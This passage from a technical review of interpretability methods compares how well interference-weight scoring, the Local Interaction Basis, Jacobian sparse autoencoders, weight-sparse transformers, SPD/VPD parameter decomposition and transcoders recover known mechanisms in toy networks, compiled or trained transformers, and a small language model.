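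In that network the real weights stand out by size. Language models are harder: for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the real and interference weights seem to overlap in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network that approximates a more complicated circuit,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\,x + b).$$

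The first formula is the target, with a sparse random matrix $A$ and a constant vector $v$. The second is the trained network, which must compress 128 features into 16 dimensions. They divided the features into eight blocks and made about a tenth of the entries within each block nonzero, so on average only about 205 of the 16,384 effective weights should be real. This setup produced the overlap they wanted, but only in networks they had not trained to convergence.

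Removing one weight at a time and measuring the loss is too slow for a large model, since ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried four scores that are faster to compute: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect with more emphasis on strongly active targets, and how often it has an effect. The scores did better at keeping the weights that matter most than at finding every real one. They checked the scores against each weight's measured effect on the loss, not against the known matrix $A$, so the comparison tests how well the scores approximate the slow method. They also ask readers to have low confidence in all these results.

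*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines this question in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. Nobody knows this model's mechanisms, but we can identify some interference with near certainty from its training data. For example, the model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, whenever this weight affects a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse.

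Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Turner and colleagues had more success estimating how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of the weights they sampled lowered the loss on average. They had expanded 2.9 million parameters into roughly 331 million effective weights between tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs, so removing all the interference would still leave tens of millions of helpful connections. They suspect that the model would look sparser when described in better units.

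### The Local Interaction Basis

Several of the researchers who later developed APD had already tried to find such units. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that replaces the neurons of each layer with new directions, chosen to interact as little as possible with those in neighbouring layers.

It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. Then it works backwards from the last layer, collecting each layer's Jacobians to the next layer's directions over the whole dataset. A singular value decomposition of the stacked Jacobians gives the new directions, and the method drops those that barely affect the next layer.

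Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity by estimating the strength of every connection between the new directions and removing the weakest until performance fell below a set limit. They compared the result with plain PCA.

| Network | Fewer connections than PCA? | Clearer directions than PCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 5 random seeds | Attention layer: all 5; MLP: 3 of 5 | No consistent advantage |
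| Small image classifier (CIFAR-10), 5 seeds | Yes, in every layer and seed | Yes, for animals versus vehicles |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | Yes, in attention and MLP layers | No |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly, in some layers | No |

Modular addition is the only one of these tasks with a known algorithm. The network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 113, and such networks usually do this with waves of a few frequencies. A good direction should therefore mostly contain one frequency. Among the ten most important directions in each of three layers, the new basis had 74 such directions over all five seeds and PCA had 68. Without one unusual seed, the new basis had 61 and PCA had 63. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that the network does not use. In the middle layer, it kept about 3 of these, compared with 14 for PCA. Grouping the directions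 into separate modules for separate frequencies worked for only some seeds.

The image classifier gave the clearest gain. The method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. When the researchers set the value along this direction to its average for the correct group, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction, although nobody knew this mechanism in advance.

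Bushnaq and colleagues call their result on GPT-2 small negative. They could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, even keeping 5 percent leaves almost 30,000 connections. They could interpret the first four directions, which track a word's position in the text, but PCA finds these too.

In this case, a gain on small networks did not carry over, although the toy results had already provided some reason for doubt. On the only network with a known algorithm, the new directions were no purer than those from PCA. The toy networks also barely tested the assumption that Bushnaq and colleagues now suspect was wrong. The method can find at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions. A modular addition network with 128 dimensions and a few frequencies probably has room for all of them, so it doesn't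 need superposition. Singular value decomposition fails on the pentagon because it has the same limit, so testing the method there would have exposed the problem immediately.

### Penalising connections between dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders avoid that limit, since they can have far more units than the layer has dimensions. But ordinary training only makes their units sparsely active and does not ask how the units in one layer affect those in the next. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two autoencoders together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$, and penalise the connections between them:

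$$L = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Here $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the reconstructions, and MSE is their mean squared error. Each autoencoder keeps only its $k$ most active units, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the second autoencoder's units with respect to the first's. With $k = 32$, at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries of $J$ can be nonzero at any position in the text, which makes the penalty practical to compute. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. Jacobian matching for transcoders trains a layer's replacement to match the layer's slopes, whereas this penalty favors units with few large slopes between them.

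In Pythia language models, Farnik and colleagues greatly reduced the number of large slopes with only slightly worse reconstructions. Because a slope describes only small changes, they also tested a larger change by lowering the activations of input units by 1, when a typical activation was 2.5. In 97.7 percent of the pairs they examined, the slope predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly.

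The main text of Farnik and colleagues' paper reports no test against a known mechanism. Instead, they compared trained transformers with ones whose weights they had reset to random values. Connections were much sparser in the trained models, and the penalty also made more difference there. This is good evidence that the method responds to something the models learned. But training can also produce interference, by packing many learned features into a narrow layer, and the comparison doesn't separate real connections from interference. A lower penalty might mean that the autoencoders have found the network's real features, or that they have moved to other features that happen to interact less.

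The penalty also leaves out much of the interference that makes a full connection graph hard to read. In the pentagon, if we count only slopes between active inputs and active outputs, one slope remains when feature 1 alone is on. Column 1 of $W^\top W$ has five nonzero entries, but the other four connections lead to outputs that the ReLU has switched off. A set of sparse Jacobians can therefore describe every input correctly without showing which connections in the whole graph are real.

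### Making the weights themselves sparse

Another option is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code with the usual objective of predicting the next token, but strictly limited the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, tightening the limit until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero.

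For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. They froze everything outside that part at its average activation. At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. The quotation-mark circuit needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

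Gao and colleagues describe no test on a known mechanism in the main text and rely instead on ablations and predictions. Deleting the small circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and the failures tracked the strength of the signal. But ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the mistake alone does not confirm the details of this circuit.

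A circuit can pass the ablation checks and still not be the mechanism that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits and then ran the search on a nonsense task for which the model could not have a real circuit. The task was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 10 nodes.

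Another of Drori's tests has a partly known answer. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search only on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model could not have relied on that shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

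Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures when pruning graphs built from its components, because a search can delete parts whose effects cancel. The commenter recommended using the random and adversarial ablations from SPD and VPD instead.

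How the weights become sparse also matters. Removing weights from a trained network does not necessarily simplify what it does. *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that circuits in pruned vision transformers were larger on average. Circuits used 7.3 percent of the attention heads and MLP units in the ordinary model, and about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more in the pruned models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in models trained to be sparse, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

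Another approach, which takes less compute, is to rewrite the weights of an ordinary model without changing what they do. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ then reads from a few positions and writes to a few others. On GPT-2 and several Qwen models, this gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders did when both replacements predicted text equally well.

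Yan and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, judge the circuits by ablation, which shows whether a circuit is enough for a task. But a circuit with few connections can still contain interference. In the pentagon, the five features have 25 direct connections to the five outputs. Drawing the two hidden dimensions as separate units reduces the total to 20, with ten connections leading in and ten leading out, but all the interference remains.

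### What a test for interference would need

Parameter decomposition has a version of the same problem, so the lack of a test with known interference, which Shi and colleagues point out, matters here too. Its pieces add up to the original weights, so it cannot discard interference. In the pentagon, the piece for feature 1 contains the one useful connection and all four unwanted ones. SPD can therefore recover all five columns perfectly without separating any real connection from interference.

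For a proper test, somebody would have to build a network in which each weight is the sum of a known circuit part and a known interference part. The harder network of Olah and colleagues comes close. The tester chose $A$ and can calculate the interference as

$$N = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}} - A.$$

But parameter decomposition splits $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ separately, and $N$ exists only in their product, so the tester would have to multiply the recovered pieces together before comparing them with $A$ and $N$.

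It would be simpler to build the circuits by hand and add a known matrix $N$ directly to one set of weights, keeping $N$ small enough for the next ReLU to remove its effects. Building by hand also guarantees that the weights are the sum of their parts. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true in trained networks. In their example, two features share one dimension with opposite signs, and both must be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding two separate circuits would give a weight of 4.

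The tester would also have to decide beforehand where $N$ belongs, because SPD's losses may not settle it. Suppose the circuit for input $i$ writes along $u_i$, and the interference from the same input adds $n_i$. A method could return two pieces or merge them into one:

$$u_i e_i^\top + n_i e_i^\top = (u_i + n_i)\,e_i^\top.$$

The merged piece still has rank one, and the network needs it on exactly the same inputs as the circuit alone. If the interference stays separate, its importance can be zero, so the importance penalty is the same whether or not the two are merged. VPD's penalty on frequent use would not separate them either. If a ReLU removes only part of the interference, merging lowers the reconstruction loss, because randomly masking separate interference would change the output.

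A convincing test would include interference weights as large as some of the real ones, so that a method could not succeed just by keeping the largest weights. It would also include small connections that look like interference but help, such as the 0.309 entries in the pentagon and some of the mixing corrections in the compressed computation network. The tester could then keep the method's settings fixed, increase $N$ gradually from zero, and record how much of $N$ ends up in the circuit pieces and how many helpful connections the method wrongly assigns to interference.

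## Do the methods find known algorithms in small transformers?

SPD found most of the expected two-step algorithm in a tiny transformer trained on a toy task. Researchers have built dozens of transformers with known circuits, but apparently no one has published scores for parameter decomposition, transcoders or sparse-connectivity methods on them.

Most of the earlier test networks process one list of numbers in a single step. The Boolean network needs two steps but still receives all its inputs at once. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, keeps a separate activation vector for each position, and uses attention to move information between positions. Of the earlier tests with a known algorithm, only the modular addition network, used for the Local Interaction Basis, has attention.

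An attention head multiplies the activation at each position by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine how much $i$ reads from $j$, and the value is what it reads:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

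Here $d$ is the length of the query. The weights $a_{ij}$ always add up to 1, which complicates ablation. If we remove a query entirely, all its scores become zero and the head reads equally from every position instead of switching off.

### Looking up an earlier token

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence "7 s 4 9 2 s", it should predict 4. This usually takes two attention layers. In the first, the position holding 4 attends to the position before it and stores the information that the previous token was s. In the second, the final s attends to the position with that information and copies its token, 4, to the output.

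In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer on a simple version of this task. Each sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, with a special token s inserted once at a random position and once at the end. The network must predict the token after the first s, which they call m. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and 16 dimensions.

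They write that the task can only be solved by passing information from s to m and then from m to the final s. Transformers can generally use another method, in which the final s finds the first s, copies its position, and reads from the next position. This network can't use it because it adds positions only to queries and keys, so the values cannot carry them. The assumed algorithm therefore has better support than the one assumed for the compressed computation network.

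### Adapting SPD to sequences

SPD's original predictor estimates a subcomponent's importance from the activations at one position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it might give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second matters more for predicting "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the predictor so that it can use the whole sequence. They also added a reconstruction loss that sets each mask to the predicted importance, with no random term, because this makes the training signal less noisy.

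Each matrix had 100 subcomponents available. The table shows the average number active at the position where the algorithm needs them and at random other positions.

| Matrix | Where the algorithm needs it | Active there | Active elsewhere | Different subcomponents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | m | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First layer, key | First s | 1.000 | 0.183 | 1 |
| First layer, value | First s | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
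| Second layer, query | Final s | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Second layer, key | m | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Second layer, value | m | 5.053 | 0.000 | 11 |

The positions match the two-step algorithm well. The counts are also more informative than they were for the compressed computation network's input matrix, because SPD had many spare subcomponents here.

Christensen and Smith think the last matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens m is. That is plausible, but the task does not determine a correct number of subcomponents to compare against. The matrix has a rank of at most 16, and in principle a network could transmit the token in fewer than 11 dimensions if it could distinguish closely spaced values.

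The single subcomponents elsewhere are possible partly because s is a fixed marker. With one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each attention score is the product of a number from the reading position and a number from the position it reads. The position with the largest or smallest key number therefore always gets the highest score. This is enough to find a marked token, but not to match an arbitrary token to its earlier copy, because a position with a middling key number would never get the highest score. The experiment therefore tests a simpler circuit than the induction heads of language models, which work for many different tokens.

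### How good was the match?

Christensen and Smith compared the active positions with the expected ones and then tested the circuit by intervention, but they did not compute a recovery score like those for the toy model of superposition. When they left positional information out of m's query in the first layer, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09. This supports their reading that the first layer finds the previous token by its position.

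The subcomponents summed almost exactly to the original weights, and the output barely changed when only the important ones were kept. But removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once is the weaker test, because subcomponents that cancel each other out can pass it. Training also used random masks, but the paper doesn't report the final loss for them.

This difference matters more with the new predictor, which receives the whole sequence and can therefore compute the positions of s and m itself. If the predictor leaves the first layer's key active at s and removes it at most other positions, m will attend to s partly because few other keys are left. Random masks make this harder by partly restoring the other keys.

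The attention patterns are a reason for caution. Christensen and Smith compared the original and decomposed attention patterns using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. If the original head put all its attention on one position, a divergence of 0.385 would mean the decomposed head put only about 68 percent there. The mismatch may be harmless if it comes from positions that don't affect the final prediction, but the paper doesn't report the divergence by position.

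### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to so little data, so SPD can use those subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers, instead of recovering the model's own. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could simply output "golf".

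To discourage this, they replaced a random subset of the decomposed layers at each step and left the rest unchanged. Parts of an invented circuit may then be missing, and the remaining parts may conflict with the original weights.

The result had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Removing their directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport, with little effect on 100 other facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores the two facts.

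Alternatively, the edit may damage the model's recognition of the name. The printed examples from the 100 facts concern other people and places, so they would not show whether the model had also forgotten Bryant's nationality or team. The true mechanism was also unknown beforehand. The VPD paper, by Bushnaq and colleagues, notes that no application of SPD had measured reconstruction under adversarially chosen ablations, though it describes this experiment as decomposing a single layer when the method covered several. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore more a demonstration of targeted editing than a test of recovery.

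### Transformers compiled from programs

We can be more certain which algorithm a transformer uses if we build the transformer from the algorithm. The *Tracr* compiler does this with programs in RASP, a small language designed to mirror a transformer. It turns operations on single positions into MLPs, and operations that select and combine positions into attention heads. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks.

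The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Every variable has its own coordinates throughout the network, so nothing is in superposition. Most weights are zero, and attention is nearly all-or-nothing because the compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need.

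These properties make the networks poor tests for methods that look for sparse mechanisms. Splitting the example network by coordinate already separates the program's variables, and a sparse-connectivity method could do well by leaving the weights unchanged. Tracr's developers recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses all the variables into fewer dimensions. The example network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. But a compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to have replaced a separate coordinate for each target position with a single number, so its source code no longer reliably described how it worked.

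### Transformers trained to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains ordinary transformers to follow a given circuit. It assigns each step of the program to an attention head or MLP, then transplants that part's activations from one input to another and trains the network to respond as the program would.

For example, the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens outputs 2/3 at the last position of "x a x". If we replace the marks with those from "a a x", the program averages 0, 0 and 1, so the network must output 1/3.

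This alone doesn't stop other heads and MLPs from contributing, so Gupta and colleagues also transplant activations into the parts outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In that task, a model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the example they plot, the trained weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

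The answer key may still be incomplete for testing parameter decomposition. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output. When they replaced activations with zeros, parts outside the circuit mattered too, possibly because the training allows those parts to make a constant contribution. SPD and VPD remove weights, which is closer to using zeros, so they could correctly identify a necessary part that the answer key leaves out.

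The key also identifies whole heads and MLPs, so it can't be used to check a rank-one piece inside one of them. Each network runs only one algorithm, so a method has little to separate by input. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on their networks because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much. Similar doubts apply to transcoders.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-discovery methods, which look for the important connections between existing heads and MLPs. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 percent of the time. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had shown no clear difference. Gupta and colleagues also found that their networks have very small gradients,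 which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. APD and L3D also rely on gradients, so they might have the same problem.

### What researchers have tested instead

Most 2026 work on these test beds has had other aims. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether language models can explain a circuit's parts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test methods for locating circuits. It also shows that making more of these networks is hard. Of 30 new candidates, 21 failed to reproduce their source program after training and one took too long to compile, leaving eight.

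Tests on circuits that people found in language models come closer to the three families, but those circuits are less certain as ground truth. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a new decomposition method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the IOI circuit. In that circuit, early heads detect the repeated name, "S-inhibition" heads steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name.

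Inside these heads, Cao and colleagues found pieces whose behaviour fitted the known roles. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from an S-inhibition head strongly suppressed its usual attention pattern. But some pieces were too general. One responded to a token after any name, where the researchers had expected a piece specific to "the token after John". The researchers give no overall recovery score, and their method does not require the pieces to sum to the original weights.

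Yan and colleagues used IOI and three other known tasks to compare their sparse factorisation with transcoders and VPD. Here too they judged the circuits by ablation, not by whether they matched the known ones. The original VPD did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough for the circuit comparison, so they used a variant trained to match the chosen matrix's outputs.

The closest test for transcoders is probably *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a language model whose neurons serve as the known units. It compares how faithfully sparse autoencoders and transcoders recover the model's MLP vectors. It provides ground truth for the units, but not for the algorithm that connects them.

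## Do the toy results carry over to language models?

Some of the toy results carry over to language models. The best evidence comes from the VPD paper, in which Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model. As on the toy networks, VPD left its spare pieces unused instead of splitting mechanisms more finely. But runs from different random starts agreed much less than they did on the toy networks. A long enough search could also find ablations that wrecked the model's predictions, even though they removed only pieces VPD had marked as unneeded.

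Nobody knows a language model's true mechanisms, so researchers can't compute a recovery score. They instead check how well the components reproduce the model's output, how few of them each input needs, and whether the output is preserved when the rest are ablated. They also check whether repeated runs agree, whether people can interpret the components, and whether editing them has the expected effects. Shi and colleagues grade such evidence on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top of the scale require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

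### Ten thousand pieces

The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, and decomposed the other 24, which hold about 28 million parameters. Of the 38,912 rank-one subcomponents available to VPD, about 10,000 were used, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

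That is fewer than nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. A description with so few components is short, but it can still be false. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a decomposition with one invented component per training text would need only one component for each text, but it would just be a lookup table.

The counts also bear on superposition. SPD found five pieces in the pentagon network's rank-two matrix, where singular value decomposition can find at most two. In the language model's second layer, VPD used 386 pieces for the four attention matrices and 462 for the two MLP matrices, so every matrix in that layer uses fewer pieces than it has dimensions. Some matrices in other layers may use more, but the totals alone are not evidence that VPD is separating superposed mechanisms as SPD did on the toy model.

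### How well do the pieces reproduce the model?

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. The original model's value of 2.71 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens. The table shows how the value changes as VPD's subcomponents replace the original weights. VPD separately stores the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, but the table leaves this difference out.

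| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, with the rest scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column expresses the loss as training progress. A value of 12 percent means the reduced model predicts no better than the original did after 12 percent of its training. Models improve slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 in the loss corresponds to losing 18 percent of the training progress.

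Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other result reported this way. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million units recovered 10 percent when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8 to 27 percent for a whole model compares well, but the two models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute about equally efficiently.

Together, the pieces assigned zero importance still help the model predict. The loss is 0.10 lower when we keep them at random strengths than when we remove them, and it is lower still when we keep them at full strength.

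Good reconstruction is necessary for a correct decomposition, but it's easy to get without one. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they could get almost perfect scores using only the important pieces if they trained for this directly. They don't train this way because the scores could then improve without the pieces capturing any more of the model's computation.

### Removing what the model should not need

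The adversarial test looks for the most harmful way to ablate the unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and the ablated model:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the ablated model gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the divergence would be at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model's divergence is higher than that because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The search had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so it could not just exploit the noise in one sentence.

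When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, a search could make the resulting decompositions perform worse than random guessing. The table shows that VPD makes this harder but does not prevent it. They say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect a better search during training to help.

This kind of search also changes the explanation of a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed. Six were enough, and with only those six the probability rose to 0.895. They formed two plausible pathways. In one, attention carried information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and in the other, the verb "lost" made a pronoun more likely. The same six predicted "her"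 when the sentence was about a lady instead of a princess.

The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when a four-step search chose how much of each removed piece to put back, even though this explanation would count as successful by most standards. A set of 14 subcomponents chosen with random masks failed just as badly. When the researchers required robustness to the search from the start, they got a set of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same search.

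The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress the pathways that would predict something else. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents identified for "The prince lost his crown", the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is its default. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents, so even this short sentence is only partly understood.

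### Transcoders on equal terms

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. VPD did better than transcoders trained in the usual way at every sparsity level they compared, whether they counted active units per module, active units per MLP output, or active parameters.

The comparison favours VPD, however, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its overall lead. For example, per-layer transcoders with 16 active units raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

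These transcoders had another weakness, though. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that the earlier transcoders have already altered. If it really computed what the MLP computes, this choice would make little difference. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy. (These figures come from a separate evaluation and do not match the losses for the whole model above.)

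| Method and training | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with altered activations |
| Per-layer transcoders, altered activations | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 with original activations |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

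Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors. This agrees with the toy results, in which transcoders produced the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. But VPD's stability is less impressive than it looks, because its training masks random subsets of the matrices and so already includes conditions similar to all three tests. A fairer comparison would use a transcoder trained on a mixture of those conditions.

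### Splitting and agreement between runs

On the toy model with an identity matrix, SPD left its spare subcomponents unused. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms, but they give counts only for the language model. They trained VPD on it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, or about 19,000 to 156,000. All four runs used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. The earlier count of 10,000 used a different criterion, so it is not directly comparable. By contrast, transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all of them.

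This is good evidence against unlimited splitting, and it matches the prediction based on the toy networks. A piece that covers only some of a mechanism's inputs is hard to fit into a faithful sum, because random and adversarial masks keep switching the other pieces back on.

A second comparison is less convincing. The researchers took each piece from a smaller decomposition and counted how many pieces in a larger one wrote in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of units had more than one match, a sign that the larger one had split them. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 percent. But two VPD runs often have little in common, so this figure could be low because many pieces have no match at all.

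We can see this in the agreement between runs that differed only in their random seed. For each piece in one run, the researchers found the most similar piece in the other and averaged the cosine similarities:

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
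| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |

Whole subcomponents score lowest partly because both of their directions have to match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions, and 0.52 times 0.48 is about 0.25. Untrained subcomponents score only 0.01, so the agreement is far above chance, but it is much weaker than in the toy model of superposition, where SPD found nearly the same columns from every seed.

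Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. Neural networks can often do the same thing in many ways, and there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. In that case, two runs could disagree and both be right. But we would then have to give up the idea that VPD finds *the* mechanisms of a network, and that idea was the reason for testing it on models with known mechanisms.

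Agreement would not settle the question either. The transcoders with the highest agreement in the table are the same kind that split their units in the other comparison. Methods can also agree because they share a bias, as APD and SPD may have done on the compressed computation network.

### Can people understand and edit the pieces?

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how interpretable the pieces are. A language model sees several examples on which a piece is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder units, and better than the units of transcoders trained on the final output. This result required ignoring importances below 0.1. The researchers justify this cutoff by noting that dropping those pieces raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94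 to 2.95.

A high score means that a piece is active in contexts that have something in common, but the network may not use the piece for what those contexts suggest. Shi and colleagues make the same point about features that are easy to describe in words.

The attention layers provide more detailed evidence. Attention has been difficult for other methods because several heads can share one behaviour, but VPD's pieces can span all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces had little effect.

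This resembles the toy induction task, in which SPD also found one query piece and one key piece for the first step. But some of the effect may not be specific to this piece, because removing a large part of a query brings the attention scores closer together, so the head would spread its attention more evenly whatever that part normally did. The interaction between the two pieces is better evidence, because it favours recent tokens and is weak or negative for more distant ones. The pieces are also barely sparse, since the model needs the query piece on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 percent.

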